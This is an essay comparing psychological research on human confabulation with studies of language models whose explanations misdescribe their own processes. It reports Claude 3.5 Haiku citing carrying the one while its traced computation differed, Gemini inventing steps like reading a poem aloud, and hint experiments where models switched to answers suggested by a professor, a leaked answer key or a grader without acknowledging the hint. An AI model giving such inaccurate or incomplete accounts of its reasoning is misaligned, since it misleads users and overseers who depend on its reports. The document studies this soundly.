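# Human confabulation research as a model for AI self-report failure

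## What confabulation is and how a self-report can fail

Confabulation is giving a false or unfounded account without realizing it. Neurologists first described it in patients with amnesia, and psychologists later found a milder form in healthy people explaining their own choices. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings, tended to take the pair on the far right, and then credited the material's color or softness. Language models produce similar answers. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers. Its reply described carrying the one, but the researchers' trace of its internal computation showed one pathway estimating the sum while another worked out the last digit.

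Both answers are self-reports, which are statements by a person or a model about its own states, choices or processes. Psychologists have studied for half a century when human self-reports go wrong. If their findings carried over to language models, we would know in advance which of a model's explanations to distrust.

### From amnesia to everyday explanations

In *What is confabulation?*, Hirstein (2009) traces the technical term to the neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke, who applied it in the early 1900s to the false memories of patients with what doctors now call Korsakoff's amnesia. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who correctly reported that he had a wife and four children but said he had been married for four months, when it had been thirty years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he falsely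 replied that they were adopted. His claim about the length of the marriage is a primary confabulation, and the adoption story he produced to defend it is a secondary one.

Over the twentieth century, clinicians extended the term "confabulation" to patients with no obvious memory disorder. Some deny that they are paralyzed and blame arthritis for an arm that will not move. Others are blind but describe what they claim to see. Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, explain actions that the half without speech controlled.

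The old definition could not cover these people, since it took a confabulation to be a false report about a memory. Hirstein finds fault with every part of it. A patient who has named the wrong day four times running may say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, and his answer is no better founded for being right. Some patients confabulate by pointing or drawing and report nothing in words. And many of the stories that amnesic patients tell go back to no memory at all. Hirstein's own definition puts poor grounding where falsity and memory used to be. A person confabulates that something is so when:

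1. she claims it;
2. she believes it;
3. her belief is ill-grounded;
4. she does not know that it is ill-grounded;
5. she should know;
6. she is confident.

Hirstein attributes conditions 3 and 4 to two separate kinds of damage, one to a source of knowledge and the other to the monitoring processes that should catch the bad answer. His evidence includes amnesic patients with intact frontal lobes, who freely admit that they cannot remember.

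Condition 5 fits clinical cases better than it fits the stocking experiment. Healthy people who choose by position have normal monitoring and no way to notice the effect, so it is hard to see why they should have known. Bortolotti accepts that such people are not usually in a position even to admit ignorance. Bortolotti and Cox had already concluded in *'Faultless' ignorance* (2009) that none of the existing definitions of this type gave sufficient conditions for confabulation. Not everyone accepts the wider use of the word, either. Berlyne reserved it for amnesia, a restriction that *Confabulation and conversation* rejects as less productive.

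Despite these disputes, a looser definition still holds and is enough for a comparison with models. Confabulation is a false or ungrounded account given sincerely, with no intent to deceive and no awareness that it is made up. Researchers cannot fully check whether a model meets even this definition. They can test whether its account matches what it did, and look for signs that it had the true account available but gave another. Whether the model is sincere in any fuller sense remains open.

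### Lies, mistakes and hallucinations

The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch called confabulation "honest lying", but confabulation and lying need different remedies. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) uses the traditional definition of lying, which is stating what one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. Pressing a confabulator for honesty will not help, because a confabulator, unlike a liar, has no better account to withhold.

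Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from confabulation. Bortolotti separates them using three imagined customers who all take the rightmost stockings and say that these were the brightest. Sylvia did choose them because she thought they were the brightest. She is mistaken about the stockings, but she reports her reason correctly, so she has not confabulated. Roberto chose his because of their position, which he does not suspect, and his explanation is a confabulation. Swati also chose by position, but she hears "why did you choose these?" as a request for a good reason to choose them, and she gives one without trying to report what caused her choice. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most likely reading of the real experiment, though she does not rule out the others.

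All three readings can apply to models too. A model that has learned a falsehood from its training text and reasons from it is in Sylvia's position. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model misinformed and does not count its error as confabulation. Swati's reading may be the most common. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a model asked why it gave an answer justifies the answer's content and does not trace its own internal workings, and people who ask seldom want such a trace. An experimenter who wants to show that a model misreports causes therefore has to make clear that the question is about causes.

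"Hallucination" is the usual name for a model's false statements about the world, such as an invented court case or a wrong date, but researchers use the term loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. A model can be right about the world but wrong about itself, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was if it got the sum right but misdescribed its method. It can also invent a fact and then accurately describe how it did so.

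### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and language models perceive nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, therefore proposed "confabulation", which means making up plausible detail and does not imply consciousness, though they conceded that fewer people know the word. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, worried more about the stigma for patients who hallucinate and suggested "AI misinformation". *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes model explanations as a possible "structural analog" of the plausible reasons, unconnected to the actual causes, that Nisbett and Wilson found.

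Hicks and colleagues object that "confabulation" makes the machine sound human. A language model always predicts likely text, some of which is true, but the term suggests that it normally consults its memory and produces falsehoods only when it has to fill a gap. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that a borrowed concept fails if the two domains are too different, if nobody can say how their parts correspond, or if the concept was already unclear. They find "confabulation" too unclear because its definition is disputed. Even if the term is narrowed to false memories of one's own past, it doesn't fit chatbots, which have no such past to misremember. People also confabulate partly to make sense of themselves in front of others, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this.

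The complaint about clarity has become stronger since computer scientists adopted the word. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) call an answer a confabulation when it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in generating text. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, a confident error that neither rephrasing nor changing the settings will correct. They would call a wrong answer about sotorasib a "semantic illusion", because the model gives the right answer on other tries.

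These objections mostly concern statements about the world, and they weaken when a model is explaining itself. The human counterpart is then the shopper explaining a choice of stockings rather than the patient with amnesia, so a model's lack of a personal past matters less. A definition based on grounding also allows for true and false outputs coming from the same process, since an explanation can be correct by luck and still be ungrounded. Pantsar and Fabry's remark about social purpose still holds, and it bears on why people confabulate. de Boer and colleagues, who favor the word "confabulation", see the likeness in observable behavior and consider the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different.

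### Causal reports and content reports

A causal report is a self-report about why someone did something or how they reached an answer, such as "I took this pair because it was softer." A content report, such as "I took the pair on the right," states what a person is thinking, attending to or choosing, without making a claim about causes. A model gives a causal report when it writes that it rejected a job applicant for lack of experience. It gives a content report when it writes only that it rejected the applicant, or that it is processing the idea of the sea.

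The human evidence against causal reports is much stronger than the evidence against content reports. Bortolotti thinks that people who confabulate about a choice generally know what they chose but lack information about how they came to choose it. Content reports can also fail. In a well-known experiment, many people defended choosing a photograph they had not picked, but only after the experimenters used sleight of hand to switch the photographs.

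A model's correct report of the content of an internal state does not by itself show introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires the report to be accurate and grounded, meaning that the internal state causes it. The model must also not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output, and the report must draw on a representation of the state rather than just put the state directly into words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, also require a causal link from state to report. Without one, they regard the report as mimicry of how people talk about themselves.

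Lindsey tested for grounding by concept injection. He added the pattern of a known concept to a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and asked the model what it noticed. The reports were accurate only some of the time. Later work has made such results harder to interpret. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that models detect interference far more reliably than they identify the concept, and that the interference pushes them toward answering yes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that an accurate report does not by itself show that the model represents the state as its own.

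An accurate report of a state's content also doesn't guarantee an accurate report of its causal role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines a method that translates activations into English. One network describes an activation, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards a close match. A close match shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, if a state differs between test conversations and real ones, the description may read "the model believes it is being tested" when the state registers only artificial formatting.

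### How a language model produces a self-report

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the text so far into activations, passes them through many layers of computation, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text the model can read at each step is its context window.

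When a user asks "why did you say that?", the question becomes part of the text and the same loop continues. The model can read its earlier answer, as any reader of the conversation can. It can also use some activations from earlier in the text, through an operation called attention. So the model could have access to the real causes of its answer, but nothing in its design makes its explanation depend on them.

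Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of mostly human writing, which includes many people's explanations of their own actions. In post-training, developers often reward replies that human raters prefer. Raters can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but they usually cannot tell whether it accurately describes the model's computation.

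Some models also use the same token-by-token loop to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer. It reads like a report of what caused the answer, but it is also part of the cause, since the model takes it as input when producing the answer.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the behavior. Experimenters usually can't measure it directly, so they use substitutes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models from several families could edit an input so that their own prediction changed. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points per doubling in size. The trend is encouraging, but a model could succeed without any insight into its own process, since an outsider who understood the task well might also guess which edit would work.

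### What would make the human research a good model

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) uses human confabulation as a cautionary analogy for model explanations, without claiming that models think like people. A cautionary analogy can be vague, but to serve as a model of AI self-report failure, the human research has to predict which self-reports will fail, under what conditions and in what direction.

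Pretraining teaches a language model to continue human writing, so it will explain itself the way people do whether or not anything inside it works the way people do. Similar fluency is therefore not evidence of a similar mechanism. Fluency is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age and had them explain their mistakes after learning the truth. The model that named its bias most fluently, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, was also the most governed by that bias.

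The stocking study suggests that explanations should be wrong when the real cause is something people would not think of as a reason, such as position, and that the errors should favor reasons that sound sensible. Explanations should be right when the real cause is also the conventional one. The addition example fits this prediction, since carrying the one is the textbook method. But a model that had simply learned from textbooks would give the same answer, so this match does not show that people and models fail for the same reason.

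Position affects models' choices too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how far an option's place in the list swayed the economic choices of four small models, with and without written reasoning before the choice. With reasoning, the estimated bias rose from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1 8B and also grew in Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen 3 8B it changed direction, from 0.305 to −1.141. The stocking study does not help predict the increases or the reversal, because its participants gave their reasons after choosing, when the reasons could no longer affect the choice, whereas these models wrote theirs first.

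## Nisbett and Wilson: reporting plausible causes instead of actual ones

The stocking study was one of several small experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people can explain their own judgments and choices. Other psychologists had already suggested that people cannot observe their higher mental processes. For example, people who are asked for their mother's maiden name, and then how they came up with it, usually say that it just came to them. But the evidence for this view came from research on perception and memory, not on judgment or choice. The view also did not account for the fact that people who cannot say how they recalled a name will readily say why they like a friend or took a job, and that some of these explanations are surely right.

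Nisbett and Wilson answered with three claims:

1. People often cannot report accurately how something influenced a judgment, a choice or another inference. They may not know that the influence was there, that they responded to it, or that they made any inference at all.
2. When people explain a response, they may not consult any memory of how it came about. They may rely instead on a priori causal theories, which are general beliefs about what usually causes what, held before the case at hand.
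3. People's explanations are sometimes correct, but not because they have observed the process. The theory they used happened to fit the case.

If the third claim is true, a correct explanation is not evidence of introspection, because an outsider with the same theories could have given it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore wanted to credit people with awareness only when their reports were more accurate than an outsider's guesses. They drew this standard from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows.

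### How a guess comes to feel like introspection

Nisbett and Wilson's account of what happens when someone asks a shopper about her stockings has four steps:

1. The shopper hears a question about causes: why did she choose this pair?
2. She searches for candidates. Some causes come to mind more easily than others, because they are vivid or because she already associates them with buying clothes.
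3. She judges how plausible each candidate is as a reason for liking stockings. Softness seems plausible, and a place on the table does not.
4. She reports the most plausible candidate with confidence, and feels that she has looked inward to find it.

The answer can go wrong at step 2, if the person never thinks of the real cause, or at step 3, if they think of it but find it too silly to accept.

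The theories she uses at step 3 come from several sources. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says he stopped because the light changed. Others are unspoken assumptions that most people in a culture share, such as that flowers please the person who receives them. People also form theories from their own experience, like a golfer who has noticed he is grouchy after a bad round, though Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people often see the patterns they already expect. A person who has no theory may pick a cause that resembles the effect in meaning.

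These theories are often true in general, but they mislead when people apply them to cases they do not fit. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, found the obvious answer, and then checked that his six worst enemies did not attend. The check is the only step that uses information an outsider lacks.

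### What people missed and what they invented

The 52 shoppers in the stocking study judged which pair was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. In a study of four different nightgowns, 378 people showed the same preference for items on the right. The experimenters had discovered the position effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the garments' smell. When they suggested to shoppers that position might have mattered, almost everyone, usually with a worried glance, denied it.

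According to Wilson's *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), shoppers chose the four pairs, from left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40% of the time. Only one shopper accepted that position had probably influenced her. She was taking three psychology courses and had just learned about order effects. She knew a better theory than the other shoppers, but she seems to have misapplied it to herself, since she had chosen the second pair from the left.

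Without a position effect, each pair should have attracted about 25% of the choices. The figures therefore imply that position changed the choices of at least about a fifth of the shoppers. It may have influenced many more, but nobody can tell which shoppers were affected, and some of those who denied any effect may have been right. The shoppers' praise for the knit or sheerness of the pair they chose is harder to defend, because the pairs were identical.

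In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word association task. Some pairs were cues for particular answers. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when naming a detergent. On average, the eight cues doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Asked to explain their answers, students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs, so forgetting cannot explain the omission.

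When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an awareness ratio for each target word by dividing the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number the cue had influenced.

Suppose that 20 of 100 students who learned the cue say "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 who did not. About 10 of the cued students would have said "Tide" anyway, so the cue influenced about 10. If 3 students report an influence, the awareness ratio is 30%. If 24 report one, the ratio is 240%, and at least 14 of them are wrong. The actual ratios for the eight words ranged from 0 to 244%.

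Even a ratio of 100% would not show self-knowledge. Suppose the cue influenced 10 of the 20 students who said "Tide", and 10 of the 20 report an influence, but at random. The totals match, yet on average only 5 of the students who report an influence were influenced, and the other 5 would have said "Tide" without the cue. A test of a language model can have the same flaw. If a hint changes a tenth of the model's answers and the model cites the hint in a tenth of its explanations, the totals match, but the model may be citing the hint for answers that the hint didn't change.

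Nisbett and Wilson found a similar problem in an earlier experiment. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, and then said things like "It just dawned on me," though one psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

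After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of Maier's participants said that the moving cord had helped. Maier also showed some people a decoy, a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew was useless as a hint. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even the people who gave the right answer may only have been naming the most plausible event they had seen.

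People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Neither cut changed the average emotional impact by a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the description increased the impact. Students whose version lacked the descriptions predicted almost the same effects as readers reported, so reading the descriptions added little to the reports.

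Another 90 students watched a film, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise did not lower their ratings, but 55% of those who heard it said that it had. Wilson later admitted that he and Nisbett had also wrongly expected the noise to spoil the film, though they thought the viewers would not realize it.

Some people even reversed cause and effect. Students watched one of two interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version liked him less and found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. His coldness had made them dislike these traits, but they said that the traits had made them dislike him.

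### When explanations should fail

Nisbett and Wilson used the four-step process to predict when people's causal reports would be wrong. Most of their examples illustrate these predictions but do not test them.

People's explanations of their choices should become less accurate with time. Within seconds of a choice, they usually still know what was in front of them and have some chance of naming the real cause. Later they may forget those details or remember something that was never there. Their explanations should also become more stereotyped, because they fill the gaps with general theories.

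Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be especially blind to what they call the mechanics of judgment. These include an item's position, the order in which people see things, contrast with the previous item, and anchoring, the pull of a number or example they have just encountered. It seems outrageous that a nightgown's place in a row could affect how good it seems, so people reject the idea even when someone suggests it.

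People make a different kind of error about context. When someone asks why we liked a film, we think about the film and ignore the room. But a noisy room, unlike position, sounds like a good reason once somebody mentions it. So we would expect people to leave out context that did affect them when the question is open, and perhaps to cite context that didn't when the question names it. The power saw result fits the second half of this prediction.

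People also easily miss nonevents, things that did not happen. A woman may correctly sense that a colleague dislikes her from the fact that he never greets her. But she is likely to cite a remark he made instead, because something he did comes to mind more readily than his silence. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook tone of voice, posture and gaze as well, because these also come to mind less readily when we have fewer words for them than for what people say.

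Finally, people expect causes to match their effects in size. The insomniacs Nisbett interviewed in an earlier study blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked an overheated room or smoking just before bed. Nisbett and Wilson thought that the same expectation encourages conspiracy theories, since it seems wrong that one weak man like Lee Harvey Oswald could change history.

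Causal reports should be accurate when the real cause comes easily to mind, is plausible, and has few plausible alternatives. If a stranger punches someone, the victim knows why he dislikes the stranger. Training can also make people accurate. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists describe the weight they give to different kinds of evidence with at least some success, but Nisbett and Wilson note that they may only be repeating the rules they learned, in which case a stockbroker might describe a colleague's judgments just as accurately.

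Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would be sure of an explanation when there are few candidate causes, when the chosen one is noticeable and plausible, and when it has accompanied the outcome before. None of these conditions requires the candidate to be the real cause, so people should be very sure of a plausible cause that had no effect and less sure of a real cause that seems odd. Nisbett and Wilson left this prediction for others to test. Their only support for it was an appeal to the reader's own introspection, which is odd because their paper questions how reliable introspection is.

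Several of these predictions apply easily to language models. The order of the options in a prompt is part of the mechanics of judgment, a user's passing remark is context, and a missing piece of information is a nonevent. If a stray space changes a long answer, the cause is far smaller than the effect. The prediction about delay is harder to apply, because a person forgets the nightgowns on the table, but a model can still read the earlier conversation as long as it remains in the context window. A model should therefore find possible causes more easily than a person does, but have just as much trouble judging which of them mattered.

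### Disputes over the evidence

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They add that they were bad at finding them, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect and many they expected not to matter did have an effect. Their own predictions were about as inaccurate as their participants' reports. This makes it less likely that they rigged the results, but the studies cannot show how often people explain their choices wrongly in daily life.

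Participants may also have given the answers the experimenters seemed to want. After the film, the experimenter apologized for the noise and asked viewers to mark any ratings it had affected, which may have encouraged them to mark some. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson accept both possibilities. Adair and Spinner went further in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), concluding that the 1977 data do not hold up when such pressures are analyzed and that the literature review was selective. The word-pair study seems less open to this objection, because students would not look foolish for saying that "ocean" brought Tide to mind, yet they left the cue out when the question was open.

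A more important concession for that study is that a cue can be necessary for an answer without being its main cause. A student may have said "Tide" both because of the cue and because his mother used it, in which case his explanation was incomplete but not false.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) attributed inaccurate reports to the questions people were asked. They argued that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. They can report it while they work or, less completely, just afterward. When asked about anything else, Ericsson and Simon argued, people have to infer the answer.

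One of Nisbett's earlier experiments illustrates their point. He and Stanley Schachter gave some people a dummy pill, told them it would cause trembling and palpitations, and then gave them electric shocks of increasing strength. These people tolerated four times as much current as people who had no pill to blame for their symptoms. The experimenter then told each of them that he had taken more shock than average and asked him why. A typical participant wondered whether building radios as a boy had got him used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. Ericsson and Simon point out that nobody could answer this question from memory, because no participant had compared himself with the average while taking the shocks.

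Reports that people give during a task seem much more accurate. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants stated a rule on each trial before placing a card, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also reread Maier's results. Everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step reported the hint, while those who said it had come in a single step did not. On this reading, people could report the stages of their thinking when there were reportable stages. Maier's decoy is still a problem for this reading, because it shows that people can also report an influence that did not help them.

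The card sorters were following rules they had put into words, so their words unsurprisingly matched their actions. But a stocking's position probably never entered a shopper's thoughts as a reason, and in that case Ericsson and Simon would also expect her to miss it. They say their theory can accommodate most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Delay does not explain the stocking result, since the experimenters asked for reasons as soon as shoppers announced their choice. Nisbett and Wilson accept that they never tried interrupting people mid-decision or training them to observe their decisions. The two sides disagree mainly about how much people could report under better conditions.

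This suggests testing a model's chain of thought separately from its reply to "why did you say that?" The chain of thought resembles the card sorters' reports in its timing, while the reply resembles the shoppers' answers.

### Did position change how the stockings felt?

Some philosophers question whether the shoppers misreported anything. Position may have made the rightmost pair stand out, and a shopper may have experienced this as extra softness or brightness. She would then have chosen the pair because it seemed softer, and her explanation would be sincere and partly right. Bortolotti accepts that this may have happened to some shoppers. They would be like Sylvia, the imagined customer who is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Even so, Sylvia may not know that position produced her belief about them.

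The study cannot show how many shoppers were like Sylvia, because the procedure Nisbett and Wilson describe did not have shoppers rate the softness of each pair before choosing. Higher ratings for the rightmost pair would have suggested that shoppers were honestly reporting a mistaken perception, while a difference that appeared only in their explanations would have made confabulation more likely.

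In the nightgown study, the items really did differ, so someone could cite a true fact in a false explanation of their choice. Bortolotti imagines a customer, Freya, who picks the right-hand nightgown because of its position but says she picked it because it was softer. The nightgown is softer, so checking that fact would not reveal that her explanation is false. The same problem arises when a model rejects a job applicant for a hidden reason and then cites a real gap in the applicant's experience.

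*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal Philosophy, challenges the usual reading in another way. It argues that skeptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. If so, the shoppers' silence about position does not show that their introspection failed. This is a reasonable defense of introspection, but it does little to defend causal reports. Someone who asks why a company rejected an applicant usually wants to know what caused the rejection, even if the interviewer could not have discovered it by introspection.

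### What Wilson later gave up

In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about the contents of their minds, including their current sensations, plans and focus of attention. They denied only that people have access to the processes that produce these contents. This distinction resembles the one between content reports and causal reports, and critics attacked it. In *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson concedes that it does not hold up well. He imagines a song that reminds him of a school incident, then of the wrestling coach involved, then of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, and then of Jesse Ventura, the governor of Minnesota. Each thought is a content, but the whole chain also looks like a process, and he can report it.

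Wilson replaced the old distinction with one between the conscious self and the "adaptive unconscious", his name for the unconscious mental processes that guide perception, judgment and action. People have to infer the cause of a response that these processes produce, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977. But they have privileged access to the cause when conscious thought produces the response, and Wilson writes that the original argument "was wrong about such cases."

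Wilson illustrates the point with a customer who decides that a chicken sandwich would be tasty and fairly healthy, orders one, and later gives those reasons. She appears to be right. But perhaps she had met a very overweight person that morning, which put her own weight on her mind. Her explanation would then describe her thoughts accurately but leave out what prompted them. Wilson suspects that few responses are purely conscious or purely unconscious, and he still believes that people greatly overrate the causal role of conscious thought. His concession is hard to apply because we would need to know which kind of process was at work before deciding whether to trust the explanation.

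Nisbett did not soften his view in the same way. In a short essay also called *Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), he still described people as very unreliable informants about why they acted or judged as they did.

Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, add that explaining a choice can change how a person feels about it. In the studies they review, people who analyzed their reasons became less satisfied with their choices and worse at predicting their own behavior. Wilson and Dunn think that people come up with reasons that are easy to recall and culturally familiar, then adopt, at least for a while, the attitude those reasons imply. A poor explanation of one choice can therefore help cause the next choice.

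## Plausible but wrong explanations from language models

If language models explain themselves the way Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, their explanations should omit actual causes that seem like poor reasons and cite plausible ones that had no effect. Models are in some ways easier to test than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without a suspected cause, and can sometimes trace the computation that produced the answer.

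### The schoolbook explanation of a sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers is the clearest example of a sensible cause that did no work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside the model when it added 36 and 59. It reached the answer in three steps, the first two of which ran side by side:

1. One pathway estimated the size of the total. It treated the numbers as roughly 36 and roughly 60 and arrived at something near 92.
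2. Another pathway worked out the last digit. The model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a total ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two results. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the sum in that conversation and found the same parallel pathways, so the model had not switched to the method it described. Its explanation was partly right, because it did combine a 6 with a 9, but the trace showed a rough estimate instead of a carry.

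Carrying the one is the kind of explicit, culturally taught rule that Nisbett and Wilson had in mind. Anyone who had to guess how a stranger added 36 and 59 would probably suggest it. Anthropic suggests that the model gives the same answer because it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide, and so developed its own method. People who learned to add at school often do carry the one, so the same answer from one of them might well be true.

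This evidence comes from one sum in one model from 2024, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The question was also ambiguous, because someone who asks "how did you get that?" may want to check the sum, and the school method is the best answer for that. The model's answer, like that of the imagined customer Swati, may therefore not have been an attempt to report a cause.

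### A poem read aloud

A second example is harder to excuse as a helpful answer to a different question. In late 2024, Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process (*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*). It produced a six-line poem and a list of six steps, from brainstorming to revision. It wrote that it had jotted down phrases, pictured elephants on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times". The model could not read anything aloud, and it did not write a chain of thought before replying, so it had no draft to revise.

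Comsa and Shanahan consider a charitable reading in which "thinking about" elephants might correspond to activations that represent elephants' features. The claim about choosing a rhyme scheme also has some basis, since the model's output depends on the text it has already written, and the first rhyming couplet made further couplets more likely. They still think by far the most plausible explanation is that the model mimicked writers' descriptions of how they work, which are common in its training text.

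This error goes beyond what Nisbett and Wilson found. A shopper who credits softness picks the wrong cause from things that were actually in front of her, whereas Gemini's account includes events that cannot have happened. Both the events and their supposed causes came from a general belief about how people, rather than language models, write poems.

Some human-sounding reports could still be true. Anthropic's researchers found that, after a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated the concept "rabbit" before it began the next line. They had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they injected "green", it ended in "green". If the model reported that it chose its rhyme word first, the report would be true. But many human poets give the same account, so the report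 would not show that the model had observed its own planning.

### How a planted cue reveals an influence

Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the traces of even short prompts. Most researchers use a faster method. They add a cue to the prompt that should be irrelevant, then check whether it changes the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave models prompts in which, for example, the answers to the sample questions followed a pattern of position, or an authority figure favored a particular answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason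 at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so the models did not omit it for lack of space.

Young extended the test in March 2026 to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The procedure had four steps:

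1. The model answers a question. Suppose it picks B.
2. Young chooses one of the wrong answers at random, say D, and adds a hint that points to it, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. The model answers again. The hint counts as an influence only if the model switches to D.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the chain of thought and judges whether it depends on the hint.

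The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so a switch to D shows that the hint had an effect, unless the model changed its answer by chance. Young made chance switches less likely by turning off the random element in the models' word choice, but he ran each question without a hint only once, so a few of the switches may be accidental. The method can still identify individual answers that a hint probably changed. Nisbett and Wilson could estimate how many people a cue had influenced, but not which ones, because a shopper cannot make the same choice afresh with the stockings rearranged.

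The text hints led models to switch answers 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. Young also scored the same texts by matching words, and used a panel of three other models to settle unclear cases. The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and the scoring method.

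| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by word matching and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

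The two methods' results differ most for the professor's belief. Word matching counts any mention of that belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as the result of their own reasoning. The students in the word-pair experiment likewise remembered the cue but did not cite it as a reason for their answers.

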